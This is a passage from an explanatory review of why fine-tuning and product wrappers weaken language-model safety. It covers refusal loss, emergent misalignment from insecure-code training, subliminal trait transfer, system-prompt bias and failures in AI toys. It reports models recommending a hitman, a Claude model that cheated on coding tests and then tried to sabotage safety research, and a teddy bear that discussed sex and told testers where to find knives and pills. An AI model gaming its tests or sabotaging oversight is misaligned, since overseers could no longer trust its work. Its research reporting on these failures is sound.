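3. **Curvature coupling.** As the weights move, the gradient turns towards the sensitive directions.

The fourth-power law follows in two steps. Let t be training time, which is roughly the number of steps times the learning rate, and let γ be the strength of the coupling. The push towards the sensitive directions starts near zero and grows in proportion to t, so the distance travelled in them grows like an accelerating car's, as γt²/2. The damage grows with the square of that distance, times the sharpness λ of the sensitive directions:

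loss of alignment ≥ about ½ × λ × (γt²/2)² = λγ²t⁴/8

Doubling the training time multiplies the distance by 4 and the predicted loss of alignment by 16. For example, a predicted loss of 0.001 after 10 steps would become 0.016 after 20 and 0.256 after 40, as long as the law's assumptions hold. Without the second condition, the weights would drift into the sensitive directions from the start, so the distance would grow in proportion to t and doubling the time would multiply the loss by only 4.

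The law depends on strong assumptions. It gives only a minimum for the loss of alignment, holds only early in training, and treats training as a smooth process rather than a series of discrete steps. "Loss of alignment" here means the KL divergence between the original model's answers and the fine-tuned model's, a statistical measure of how much they differ. No simple formula converts this divergence into a rate of compliance with harmful requests, which cannot exceed 100% and so cannot keep multiplying by 16.

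The experiments test only part of the account. Springer and colleagues confirmed in two small models that sensitivity is concentrated in a few directions. They also calculated how far fine-tuning on seven datasets had moved the weights along those directions. With full fine-tuning, this overlap was mostly larger for the datasets that did more harm, but it did not distinguish the 100 Alpaca examples chosen by He and colleagues' method. With LoRA, the pattern was unclear. They did not measure the curvature coupling, which would have taken too much computation, or check whether the damage grows with the fourth power of time. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) disputes even the first condition, arguing that safety does not have separable directions of its own.

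### Does the damage need conflicting examples?

In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether a developer could avoid the damage by leaving out conflicting examples. They used the original Llama 3.1 8B and two versions with extra refusal training, neither of which complied with any of the 330 harmful requests. They fine-tuned all the weights on 100 Alpaca examples, chosen either at random or for having the least gradient conflict. They ranked conflict in two ways, one based on He and colleagues' work and the other on a method by Guan and colleagues.

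| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | Before fine-tuning | 100 random examples | 100 least conflicting, He ranking | 100 least conflicting, Guan ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6% | 76% | 53% | 67% |
| With 256 extra safety examples | 0% | 83% | 54% | 62% |
| With 10,000 extra safety examples | 0% | 63% | 55% | 71% |

Every version complied with more than 52% of the harmful requests afterwards, even with the least conflicting examples. Guo and colleagues conclude that conflict affects how severe the damage is, but that the damage can occur without it.

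The test is weaker than it looks because its version of the He ranking compares each example only with harmful answers. He and colleagues had tried that one-sided ranking, and it failed. The 100 lowest-ranked Alpaca examples gave a rate of 53%, higher than the 47% from the 100 highest-ranked. The lowest-ranked examples became nearly harmless, at 4%, only when the ranking also compared examples with safe answers. The 53% to 55% in the table may reflect this known fault. The Guan ranking is a separate check, but it may not have measured conflict well either, because its "least conflicting" examples did more harm than random ones with the most heavily safety-trained version.

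The training was also harsh enough to damage the original Llama's general knowledge. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, fell from 69% to 55% after 100 random examples and to 28% after 5,000, close to the 25% expected from guessing. After training on 100 examples with LoRA, the original model complied with 2% of harmful requests, less than before training, but the rates for the versions with extra safety training still rose to 25% and 11%.

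### Harm that the model represents but does not act on

Guo and colleagues propose that harmless fine-tuning leaves the model's internal representation of harm intact but breaks its connection to the answer. They call this connection routing. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, each of which updates an internal state, and the last state determines the next token. In the aligned model, a refusal signal grows through the later layers and ends up stronger than the compliance signal. When Guo and colleagues decoded the state after each layer of the fine-tuned model, the refusal signal still grew, but the compliance signal grew earlier and ended up stronger.

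They then copied internal states from the aligned model into the fine-tuned one, just before it wrote its first token. Copying the final layer's state restored 97% of the aligned model's preference for refusing, but that copy would work wherever the damage was, because the model computes its next token almost directly from that state. The more informative result is that copies at earlier layers restored less, which suggests that the fine-tuned model's later layers pushed it toward compliance even when they received the aligned model's state.

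The damage was also easy to reverse. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, training on 10 safety examples brought the rate of harmful answers back to 0%. After fine-tuning on 5,000, 50 safety examples were enough. A model seems unlikely to relearn everything about harm from 10 examples, so much of the original structure probably survived. Starting the answer with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" cut one model's rate from 60% to 2% without any training. This is weaker evidence for routing, because Qi, Panda and colleagues got the same effect from base models without refusal training.

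Other work supports the idea that models recognise harm separately from refusing. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found one internal direction for harmfulness and another for refusal. Pushing the model's state along the harmfulness direction made it treat harmless instructions as harmful, while pushing along the refusal direction tended to produce refusals without reversing its judgement of harm. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a model's internal state can register harm even when the model is far into writing a harmful answer. The signal is clear when an experimenter inserts the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn.

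Some fine-tuning can also change the representation itself, which neither result rules out. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), training Llama 3.1 8B on just 10 harmful examples displaced the refusal directions. The routing explanation may therefore fit accidental damage better than deliberate attacks.

### Learning to answer what the model used to refuse

Chat models sometimes refuse harmless requests because the requests resemble harmful ones. Training a model to answer such requests teaches it to replace a refusal with an answer. *Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the model can then also answer requests that really are harmful. The training data contained only harmless requests and answers, and a moderation model flagged none of it.

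Compliance learned from harmless data spreads to harmful requests only if the model initially refuses many of the training requests and cannot easily tell them apart from other requests. Wang and colleagues compared two harmless datasets whose requests Llama 3.1 8B initially refused more than 90% of the time. One had a superficial feature that the model could learn to disregard, and after training on it the model failed to refuse 5% of harmful requests. After training on the other, which had no such feature, it failed to refuse 69%.

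In another experiment, Wang and colleagues kept the answers fixed and varied only how often the model initially refused the requests. As this rate rose from 6% to 88% across four datasets, the average harmfulness of the model's answers to harmful requests rose from 1.07 to 2.03 on a scale from 1 to 5. Training on the original Alpaca examples had no effect, with a score of 1.01 before and 1.00 after. The use of LoRA in this experiment may explain why this result differs from the 76% in the table above, which came from the same model and similar data. LoRA also prevented most of the damage to the original Llama in Guo and colleagues' study.

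This could happen by accident in the doctors' app. Suppose the upstream developer made the model so cautious that it refuses ordinary questions about doses. The hospitals' records answer such questions, so training on those records would push the model from refusing to answering. It is unknown whether the training data for real products contains enough such examples to have this effect. When Wang and colleagues mixed their special examples with ordinary ones, most of the harm appeared only once the special ones made up more than 70% of the data.

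### Which developer's choices matter, and how to tell the accounts apart

| Account | Depends on the upstream developer's choices | Depends on the downstream developer's choices |
|---|---|---|
| Shallow alignment | How far into an answer the refusal training reaches | How the example answers begin; the size of the first steps |
| Gradient conflict | Where the original training left the weights, which affects every example's gradient | Which examples to use, and in what format |
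| Curvature | How sharply refusals depend on a few directions | The new task, the training time and the learning rate |
| Routing | How refusal training connects recognised harm to the answer | Whether to train all the weights or a LoRA add-on, and on how much data |
| Safety Offset Learning | Which harmless requests the model refuses | Whether the examples answer those requests |

*Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* examines the similarity between the upstream developer's safety-training data and the downstream data as a factor in weakened refusals. In most commercial arrangements, nobody holds both datasets, so nobody can calculate this similarity.

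Some of these accounts are compatible. Shallow alignment places the weakness in the opening of the answer and routing places it in the last layers of the network, but both could describe the same damage. Gradient conflict and curvature are harder to reconcile because they predict different changes early in training. An experimenter could test them by holding the learning rate constant and measuring the divergence from the original model's refusals after every early step. If the divergence grew by a factor of about 4 when the training time doubled, that would point to gradient conflict, in which training pushes against refusals immediately. A factor of about 16 would point to curvature, in which the damage comes from a bend in the training path.

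Repeating Guo and colleagues' experiment with He and colleagues' two-sided ranking would settle whether conflict is necessary. If the lowest-ranked examples still produced rates above 50%, that would be strong evidence against conflict as a general explanation. The experiment should also be run with LoRA or a lower learning rate, since results from training that badly damages a model's general knowledge are weak evidence about careful fine-tuning.

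To test the routing explanation, an observer can measure how accurately harmfulness can be read from the model's internal states before and after harmless fine-tuning. If that accuracy fell along with refusals, the claim that the model still represents harm would be wrong. Safety Offset Learning is the easiest explanation to test on a real product. The developer can run the training requests through the original model, remove the ones it refuses, and fine-tune again on the rest. If the harmful-compliance rate rises just as much, something other than the removed requests caused the increase.

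## Why can training on one narrow task change behaviour elsewhere?

A model with weakened refusals does harm mainly when someone asks it for something harmful. Fine-tuning can also lead a model to give harmful answers to innocent questions, on subjects the fine-tuning data didn't cover. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, where "misalignment" means behaviour that conflicts with what people want from a model.

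### The insecure-code experiment

The best-known case comes from Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming examples. In each one, a user asked for code and the answer contained a security hole, with no comment or warning. For instance, one user asked for a function that copies a file, and the code they got also let everyone on the computer change the copy. After training, the model wrote insecure code for more than 80% of new programming requests, as expected.

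Betley and colleagues then asked the fine-tuned model eight open-ended questions that had nothing to do with programming. GPT-4o graded the answers from 0 to 100 for how well they fitted human values, and coherent answers that scored below 30 counted as misaligned. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, and the original GPT-4o never did. The fine-tuned model encouraged a bored user to look through the medicine cabinet for expired drugs and suggested a hitman to a user who had had enough of their husband.

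The researchers had picked those eight questions because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions they had chosen in advance, the rate was 6%, as Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*. The 20% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often a customer would see such answers, though 6% would still be far too high for a product.

The discovery was an accident. Owain Evans, who supervised the project, told the podcast AXRP (2025) that the group had been testing whether models can describe their own habits. Models trained on insecure code gave themselves low scores for alignment, so Jan Betley asked them some unrelated questions to check whether the scores were right. Evans at first suspected that the training had simply broken the model and that some of its random answers happened to sound malicious.

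Three control experiments count against that suspicion. Fine-tuning on secure code did not produce similar behaviour, so training on thousands of programs isn't enough to cause it. Fine-tuning a model to accept harmful requests did not produce it either. In the third control, the answers contained the same insecure code, but the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class on computer security, and the effect largely disappeared. This control is the most informative because if insecure code simply damaged the model, it should have done so whether or not the user asked for it. Betley and colleagues conclude that the apparent intent behind the answers matters more than their content, an idea that also underlies a precaution called inoculation prompting.

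The educational control does not work on every model. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) repeated the comparison on a 14-billion-weight Qwen model. The versions trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and those trained on the educational data did so 4.5% to 8.0% of the time. The role of intent is therefore well supported for GPT-4o but much less certain for smaller models.

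### Could it happen by accident?

Few companies would knowingly train a model on 6,000 insecure programs, though Betley and colleagues note that a security team might do so to test attacks on its own systems. Other narrow datasets also cause broad misalignment, including bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless tips for extreme sports, but language models wrote most of these. When OpenAI researchers used incorrect answers written by people, the resulting misalignment came with incoherence, so part of it may have been ordinary damage to the model. According to Betley and colleagues' summary of the same work, emergent misalignment appeared only when at least 75% of the examples were insecure code. A few bad programs in a large, otherwise sound dataset are therefore unlikely to cause it.

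Evans describes a more realistic case in the 80,000 Hours interview *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*. Anthropic trained a Claude model on automatically scored coding tasks, as it does for its products, but the model could score highly on some tasks by cheating. As it learned to cheat, it also developed bad behaviour unrelated to coding. When researchers gave it real work on a safety project, it tried to sabotage the research. A downstream developer who rewards a model for passing automatic tests could make the same mistake, even if the data contained no malicious examples.

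### Why a refusal test can miss it

Betley and colleagues compared the insecure-code models with models they had fine-tuned to accept harmful requests. The insecure-code models typically still refused openly harmful requests, but gave harmful answers to innocent questions, such as recommending a hitman. The other models did the reverse. A developer who measured only how often a model complies with harmful requests could therefore see no change in an insecure-code model after fine-tuning.

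The two failures can still occur together. *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment in LLMs*, by Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues, found that removing a model's refusals in a single domain, such as cybersecurity, can itself produce emergent misalignment. Anthropic trains some models to answer every request and keeps them for internal testing. Evans told 80,000 Hours that these models also turned out to have somewhat malicious tendencies, which Anthropic had not intended.

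An overall misalignment rate also doesn't show which kinds of misbehaviour a model has picked up. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and measured eight behaviours separately, including deception, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and hostility to humans. They left out test questions from the same domain as the training data. Models with nearly the same overall rate often differed greatly in what they did wrong. The bad answers in the training data seem to cause the harm, since models trained on the same requests with good answers changed very little. However, Domingues and colleagues trained each model only once per dataset, so some of the differences in what the models did wrong may be due to chance.

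### The same data in different foundation models

After fine-tuning on the insecure-code dataset, GPT-4o-mini showed almost no emergent misalignment, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, and the newer GPT-4.1 did so about 50% of the time. If all three began near zero, the double difference is about 20 percentage points between the first two and about 30 between the last two. The insecure code is a downstream fault, which the developer could find by inspecting the data. The advice about hitmen is an interacting failure, because it is absent from the data and appears in only some foundation models. A customer who upgraded from GPT-4o to GPT-4.1 and reused the same dataset would have got a much more misaligned model.

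Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, then tested 12 open models from the Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek and GPT-OSS families. They fine-tuned two versions of each open model, one on secure code and one on insecure code. Each version completed 240 neutral sentences, such as one about what the speaker would do after a betrayal, and Claude Haiku 4.5 graded the completions from 0 to 10. The table shows how many points lower the insecure-code version scored than the secure-code version. This comparison excludes any harm caused by training on code in general.

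| Model | Weights | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70 billion | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, base model | 671 billion | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 |
| Qwen3-30B, base model | 30 billion | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 |
| Seven others | 4 to 120 billion | no consistent effect | no consistent effect |

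Only the first two models were clearly affected in both runs. Larger models tended to have larger gaps, with a correlation of 0.67, so size accounts for a little under half of the variation. That correlation is based on 13 models and is mostly due to a few very large ones. One of the 13 is GPT-4o, whose size is an outside estimate.

*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* used other narrow datasets to produce the effect even in small models, some with as few as half a billion weights. When Schreiber and Goldstein replaced the code with reckless medical advice, all 12 models they tested became misaligned, although their test included questions about safety and harm, which are close to what the training taught. Evans suggested to 80,000 Hours that a model has to understand why an answer is bad before training on it can affect behaviour elsewhere. Recognising reckless medical advice takes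 much less skill than noticing a security hole and realising that the user doesn't know about it. An experiment with artificial tasks in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment* (2026) fits Evans's suggestion. The effects of training on bad answers spread further to other domains when the model had previously been good at the task, though the comparison covered only six tasks.

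### Can a developer stop in time?

Schreiber and Goldstein argue that emergent misalignment results from training for too long. They saved a copy of each model every 5 steps in a run of about 40, then looked for the last copy that was not measurably less aligned than its secure-code counterpart. In five of the seven runs with emergent misalignment, that copy had learned at least 90% of the insecure-code task. In the other two, it had learned 75% and 87%. One DeepSeek run could have stopped at step 8 with 93% of the task learned. OpenAI's service did not offer intermediate copies of GPT-4o, so Schreiber and Goldstein instead cut the learning rate to 3% of the default, which removed about three quarters of the misalignment and kept nearly all of the skill.

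Early stopping failed on the medical data. Misalignment appeared on average when the models had learned 39% of the task, and no model reached 90% without it. Even for code, Betley and colleagues doubt that stopping early is a simple remedy. In their tests, a Qwen model with 32 billion weights kept getting better at the task after misalignment had begun to grow. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* tried 29 ways of varying the learning rate during training, on one model and one dataset. None improved behaviour elsewhere without a higher training loss.

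These results conflict less than they seem to. A developer can often avoid most of the misalignment by giving up the last few per cent of task performance, and the schedules in that last experiment required no loss of performance. The size of the loss depends on how closely the task resembles the harm, and a finding of "not measurably less aligned" in a sample of 720 answers doesn't rule out a small effect.

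### What experts expected

After the first version of the insecure-code paper came out in 2025, some people said online that the result was obvious. Evans had expected this reaction, so before publication his group surveyed AI safety researchers who did not know the results. He described the survey in a thread reproduced in *On Emergent Misalignment*, by the blogger thezvi. Each researcher read a long list that mixed the real findings with other plausible results, and judged how surprising each would be. The researchers found the real ones highly surprising, especially the praise of Hitler and the hostility to humans.

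Evans has since called it "a little survey", and rating a result as surprising is easier than forecasting it. The survey is decent evidence that specialists did not see the danger, but it only weakly supports the claim that nobody could have. The supplement to *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* adds that its authors know of no earlier prediction of this kind of behaviour.

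Evans also replied to the critics that a good theory has to account for all the findings, including how small changes to the training data prevent the effect. For example, the same insecure code has little effect on GPT-4o when a teacher asks for it in the training data. This is harder to explain than bad training producing bad behaviour, which is easy to accept in hindsight.

### A bad character that is easy to learn

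Before a language model becomes an assistant, it learns to predict text from the internet, which requires imitating many kinds of writers, some of them malicious. Post-training then makes it answer as one persona, the helpful assistant. One explanation is that training on insecure code strengthens a different persona already in the model, one that would quietly harm a user, and that this persona then also answers questions unrelated to code, such as those about boredom and husbands.

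Betley and colleagues report that OpenAI researchers looked for such a persona inside a model and found an internal feature associated with a "toxic persona". The feature became stronger after training on insecure code and was active on questions unrelated to programming. Some of OpenAI's reasoning models also wrote, in the reasoning they produce before answering, that they needed to adopt a "bad boy persona". Betley and colleagues produced the effect in a base model too, so the upstream developer's safety training cannot be the only source of the misaligned persona.

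Nadaf tested this more directly. He had an unmodified Qwen model read the same answers twice, once with an instruction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once with an instruction describing the speaker as cautious. From the difference between the model's internal states in the two readings, he derived a small set of directions representing the reckless speaker. These directions overlapped strongly across four unrelated domains. When Nadaf removed them from the model's internal state throughout fine-tuning, misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0%. Removing random directions had no effect. When he added the reckless-speaker directions to the original model without fine-tuning, up to 45.4% of its answers were misaligned.

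Adding the directions gives stronger evidence than removing them. It shows that the original model already had a way to behave badly on many subjects. Removing them also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so the drop to 0% could just mean that the training failed. Nadaf tested only one model.

A second explanation deals with why training would pick a broadly bad persona when a narrow habit would do. Evans's argument to 80,000 Hours is that an assistant who is malicious about everything is a more familiar character than one who sabotages Python code and is otherwise kind and honest. Probability theory gives a way to write this down:

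odds of broad to narrow after training = odds before training × (probability of the data if broad ÷ probability of the data if narrow)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that pre-training text makes the broadly malicious assistant 100 times as likely as the narrow one. Both would write the insecure code, so the fraction in brackets is 1 and the odds stay at 100 to 1. This would also explain the educational control, because a helpful assistant writes insecure code for a teacher who asks for it, so the data are no evidence against the helpful assistant. A neural network does not calculate these odds, and the formula is only an analogy for what training tends to do.

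There is some direct support for this account. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* summarises one experiment in which a generally misaligned solution consistently reached a lower loss on narrow harmful data than a narrow solution did. Evans (2025) also notes in the talk *Emergent Misalignment* that the examples push the model to behave maliciously in code, with no opposing pressure to behave well elsewhere. The training applies no pressure to preserve refusals either.

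### Objections to the persona account

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that talk of evil personas makes an ordinary process sound mysterious. They think that what looks like a change of character is just the model generalising from its training data to similar questions. They trained six models from the Qwen, Gemma and Olmo families and raise three main objections.

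The first concerns format. They rewrote bad medical advice as programming exercises, and insecure code as advice, without changing the content. The advice format produced much more misalignment than the code format, with an average difference of about half. A change of persona should not depend so heavily on format. Similarly, Betley and colleagues had already found that their insecure-code models gave more misaligned answers when a question asked for the reply in the form of Python code.

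They also looked for a common direction of misalignment inside the fine-tuned models. In the Olmo model, the directions from medical and financial advice had a similarity of 0.77, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The similarity between the directions from medical advice and insecure code was −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice made it more misaligned.

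In one comparison, fine-tuned models behaved worst on questions that the original model represents similarly to the training data, a pattern that might help to forecast the effect. Models that were only instructed to be evil showed no such pattern.

These results rule out the simplest version of the persona account, in which every narrow dataset makes the model adopt the same evil persona in every context. They fit better with Evans's description of a fine-tuned model as a mixture, which sometimes responds with its old helpful persona and sometimes with one of various misaligned ones. The choice of persona could depend on how much the question resembles the training data. This version is harder to test, though, because almost any pattern of behaviour fits some mixture of personas.

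Li and colleagues' results conflict more directly with those of Nadaf, who found that code shares the same core directions as medical, financial and sports advice. The two studies measured different things, since Nadaf took his directions from an unmodified model and Li and colleagues took theirs from fine-tuned ones. An experimenter could settle the matter by extracting Nadaf's directions from Li and colleagues' Olmo model and adding them to it. If the directions produced both the kind of misalignment that insecure code causes and the kind that medical advice causes, the shared persona would be much more credible.

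### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Subliminal learning is the transfer of a trait from one model to another through data that appears unrelated to the trait. A careful reader therefore can't see that anything is wrong with the training examples, as they could in emergent misalignment. Cloud and colleagues discovered the effect, and *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Experimenters instruct a "teacher" model to love cats and then have it continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They discard anything except numbers and fine-tune a "student" model on 10,000 of the lists. The student then answers "cat" much more often than before when asked for its favourite animal. Cloud and colleagues also found that misalignment can pass between models this way.

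They also concluded that the teacher and the student probably have to start from the same weights, which in practice means the same foundation model. They had failed to transfer traits between models with different starting weights, and they had a mathematical argument, which a simplified version can illustrate. Suppose that the teacher differs from the student by a small change Δ to the weights, which gives it the trait. On any prompt, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about JΔ, where J is a table of how much each output responds to each weight. A training step that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by ηJᵀJΔ, where η is the learning rate. The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is

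Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η × (length of JΔ)²

which cannot be negative. To a first approximation, imitating the teacher on any subject at all moves the student towards the teacher's change, or at worst does not move it away. If the student starts from different weights, its table J is different and the guarantee is lost.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) gives a compatible account of what the student learns. The instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's internal state in a roughly constant direction, and fine-tuning on the numbers produces a similar shift in the student. Different models represent cats with different directions, so fine-tuning one model on another's numbers does little to pass on the preference.

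Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, dispute that the teacher and student models must share their starting weights. They worked with families of small models that differ in known ways, and compared students of a biased teacher with control students. The table shows how often a student's preference for the chosen animal exceeded that of every control, and the typical gain in those cases.

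| Teacher and student (Pythia models unless stated) | Runs above every control | Median gain in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different design (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

Traits can therefore pass between different models, but the effect is usually tiny. The original claim was too strong as a general rule, but it still describes well where the risk is greatest. The Pythia models in the first four rows have only 160 million weights, so they may not represent commercial ones.

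Researchers also dispute whether the effect depends on LoRA. The size of LoRA's correction to the weights is set by its rank, which was 8 in the example of 4,096 by 8 grids. Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen model on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves. Before training, the Qwen model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers about favourite animals. After training, the figure was 50.4% at rank 32 but only 10.3% at rank 512, and full fine-tuning had no effect. The preference also mostly disappeared when the test used different standing instructions from those used in training. Blank and colleagues also saw subliminal learning only with low-rank training.

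Tang and colleagues did produce the effect with full fine-tuning, so LoRA isn't strictly necessary, at least in a very small model. For larger open models, the evidence suggests the effect is fragile and depends heavily on LoRA settings and on matching instructions. That is only mildly reassuring, because many downstream developers use LoRA and keep the same standing instructions in training and in the product. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose training method customers could not see.

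Subliminal learning is an unusually clear example of an interacting failure, because the same lists of numbers can change one foundation model and leave another almost untouched. A downstream developer who read every line of those lists would find nothing to remove. Inspecting the foundation model may not be enough either, since it can contain a hidden fault that surfaces only after the developer's own training. *All-in-One* (Zhan, Egashira and colleagues, 2026) cites an attack of this kind by Gloaguen and colleagues, and also demonstrates hidden faults that appear when a developer compresses a model or merges it with another.

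## What goes wrong when a model is wrapped without being retrained?

A downstream developer who doesn't change the weights avoids every training effect described so far, and the model keeps any refusal behavior it had at release. But its answers still depend on everything in its input, which in a finished product comes from several parties. The wrapper also determines who receives the answer and what happens to it next.

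### When several parties write the instructions

A chat model takes instructions from the system prompt, a block of standing instructions that comes before the conversation, and from the user prompt, which is what the person types. OpenAI's published rules for its models rank OpenAI's own instructions highest, then the downstream developer's, then the user's. Models learn this ranking in training, as they learn refusals, so they don't always follow it.

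*Position is Power* (Neumann, Zafar and colleagues, 2025) points out that each party usually sees only the prompt layer it wrote. If a product treats some customers worse than others, its developer can't tell whether the cause is its own prompt, somebody else's, or the two together.

Neumann and colleagues tested whether the layer itself matters. They told six commercial models who they were talking to, using 50 descriptions such as "Christian" or "union leader". This information went either into the system prompt or into the user's message. For every audience, each model then wrote 200 words about each of the 50 groups, and a program that rates the tone of text scored how negative each description was, on a scale from 0 to 1. The measure of bias was

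spread = average over described groups of (highest negativity for any audience − lowest negativity for any audience)

A spread of 0 would mean the model describes every group in the same tone, whoever is asking. The table shows how much larger the spread was when the audience was specified in the system prompt than when it was specified in the user's message.

| Models (smaller, larger) | Smaller model | Larger model |
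|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o | −0.003 | 0.127 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.062 | 0.197 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.227 | 0.335 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet described centrists as people who prop up an unequal status quo when the system prompt identified the user as a socialist. When the same information was in the user's message instead, the model described centrists neutrally, as people who borrow ideas from left and right.

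However, the two versions differed in wording as well as position. Only the system prompt told the model to answer "in a way that stays true to the nature of this identity". That instruction may account for much of the effect, since a model that writes a partisan description for a partisan reader is arguably following it. A cleaner experiment would put the same words in both places.

The differences between models are harder to dismiss, because all six received the same prompts. Changing the layer had almost no effect on GPT-4o mini but a large effect on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the two effects differ by about 0.34. A developer who tested this system prompt only on GPT-4o mini would have concluded that it was harmless.

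In a second experiment, the models ranked four cases by priority in each of 40 scenarios, such as who should receive an organ transplant. Neumann and colleagues compared the rankings using Kendall's τ. Four cases make six pairs, and without ties τ is the number of pairs in the same order minus the number in reversed order, divided by six. Identical rankings score 1, and swapping two neighbours gives (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. In the transplant scenario, Gemini 1.5 Pro made one such swap and began answering in slang when the statement that the user was Black moved from the user's message to the system prompt.

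In five of the six models, system prompts moved the rankings further from those given with no audience. This evidence is weaker than the evidence on tone because the gaps were fairly small and the published error bars show variation between demographic groups rather than statistical uncertainty.

Neither experiment tests what happens when the upstream and downstream developers' instructions conflict, because the providers keep their own system prompts secret. Neumann and colleagues suggest using models with public weights to separate the two layers of instructions.

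### Ordinary errors with new consequences

Some wrappers retrieve the passages that most resemble the user's question, and the model bases its answer on them. This usually makes invented facts less common, but the model can summarise a document faithfully and still be wrong because the search found the wrong document.

In the doctors' app, for example, the search might return last year's list of medicines. The model would summarise the list correctly, and a tool would file the summary in the patient's record, where another doctor would assume it was current. In an ordinary chat, somebody would have read the answer before acting on it.

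Miko 3, a talking robot sold for children aged 5 to 10, shows how one component can pass its error to another. Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025) tested it for the consumer group US PIRG Education Fund in *Trouble in Toyland 2025*. The speech recognition sometimes transcribed "Hey Miko" as "CS GO", the short name of a shooting game for players aged 17 and over. When a researcher said "Hey Miko, dance", the robot explained how players of the game dance to show off. The researchers had set the user's age to 5 in some of these tests.

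The answer was reasonable for the text the chatbot received. Mishearing a name is a common fault in speech recognition, but it had narrower consequences in older toys. Mattel's Hello Barbie, from 2015, chose its replies from thousands of prewritten lines, so a misheard word could only trigger the wrong line. A language model can talk about anything the microphone appears to have picked up. The harm in this case was slight because Miko 3 never described the game's violence.

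People can catch many such errors if their work already involves checking. Moss, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Context*, interviewed 17 engineers at a large chip company whose internal tools wrapped GPT models and in some cases retrieved company documents. The engineers often had trouble with the tools, but inaccuracy worried them less than the difficulty of controlling what context the tools used. Their normal work already required them to verify results. The researchers sought out intensive users, who may be better than most at spotting bad answers. This routine checking is absent when a child talks to a robot or a program files summaries automatically.

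### A filter and a model that miss the same things

Many products rely on both the model's refusals and a separate filter. The chance that a harmful request gets a harmful answer through to the user is

P(model answers) × P(filter misses the answer, given that the model answered)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model answers 5% of harmful requests, and that the filter misses 10% of harmful texts when its maker tests it alone. If the failures are unrelated, 0.5% of harmful requests succeed. But the requests that get past a model's refusals are often politely worded or made gradually, and these conversations may also be hard for a filter to catch. If the filter misses 60% of the harmful answers the model gives, 3% of harmful requests succeed, six times as many. Neither developer would see this in its own test results, because measuring the 60% requires running both parts together.

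The model and its filter can also share a standard that doesn't fit the product. A model for adults may explain a sexual practice in plain language, and a filter built for adults will let the explanation through. If the product is a teddy bear, the explanation reaches a child even though both parts worked as their makers intended.

### The teddy bear that talked about sex

Kumma is a $99 teddy bear from the Singapore-based company FoloToy. When Murray and colleagues tested it in 2025, it ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o by default, and owners could switch to other companies' models on a web page. FoloToy supplied the bear, the content moderation and the software around the model. Landymore reports in *Another AI-Powered Children's Toy Just Got Caught Having Wildly Inappropriate Conversations* that FoloToy told PIRG it did not use OpenAI's filters.

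OpenAI supplied the model, and its policies required customers to "keep minors safe". It told PIRG that it offered tools for detecting harmful content and monitored its service for violations. It also said that ChatGPT was not meant for children under 13. Each company had some safeguards, but OpenAI left it to FoloToy to make the model suitable for children.

In short exchanges about sex or drugs, Kumma tended to give a little information and then change the subject. It was more forthcoming about household dangers, and with GPT-4o it told the researchers where to find knives, pills, matches and plastic bags. In conversations lasting ten minutes to an hour, it discussed sexual practices in detail and introduced ones the researchers had not mentioned. With a Mistral model, it gave step-by-step instructions for lighting a match and warned that matches are for grown-ups.

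The tests show that Kumma could say these things to a child, but not how often it would. Adults asked the questions, Murray and colleagues thought a child was unlikely to ask them in quite the same way, and the toys often answered the same question differently.

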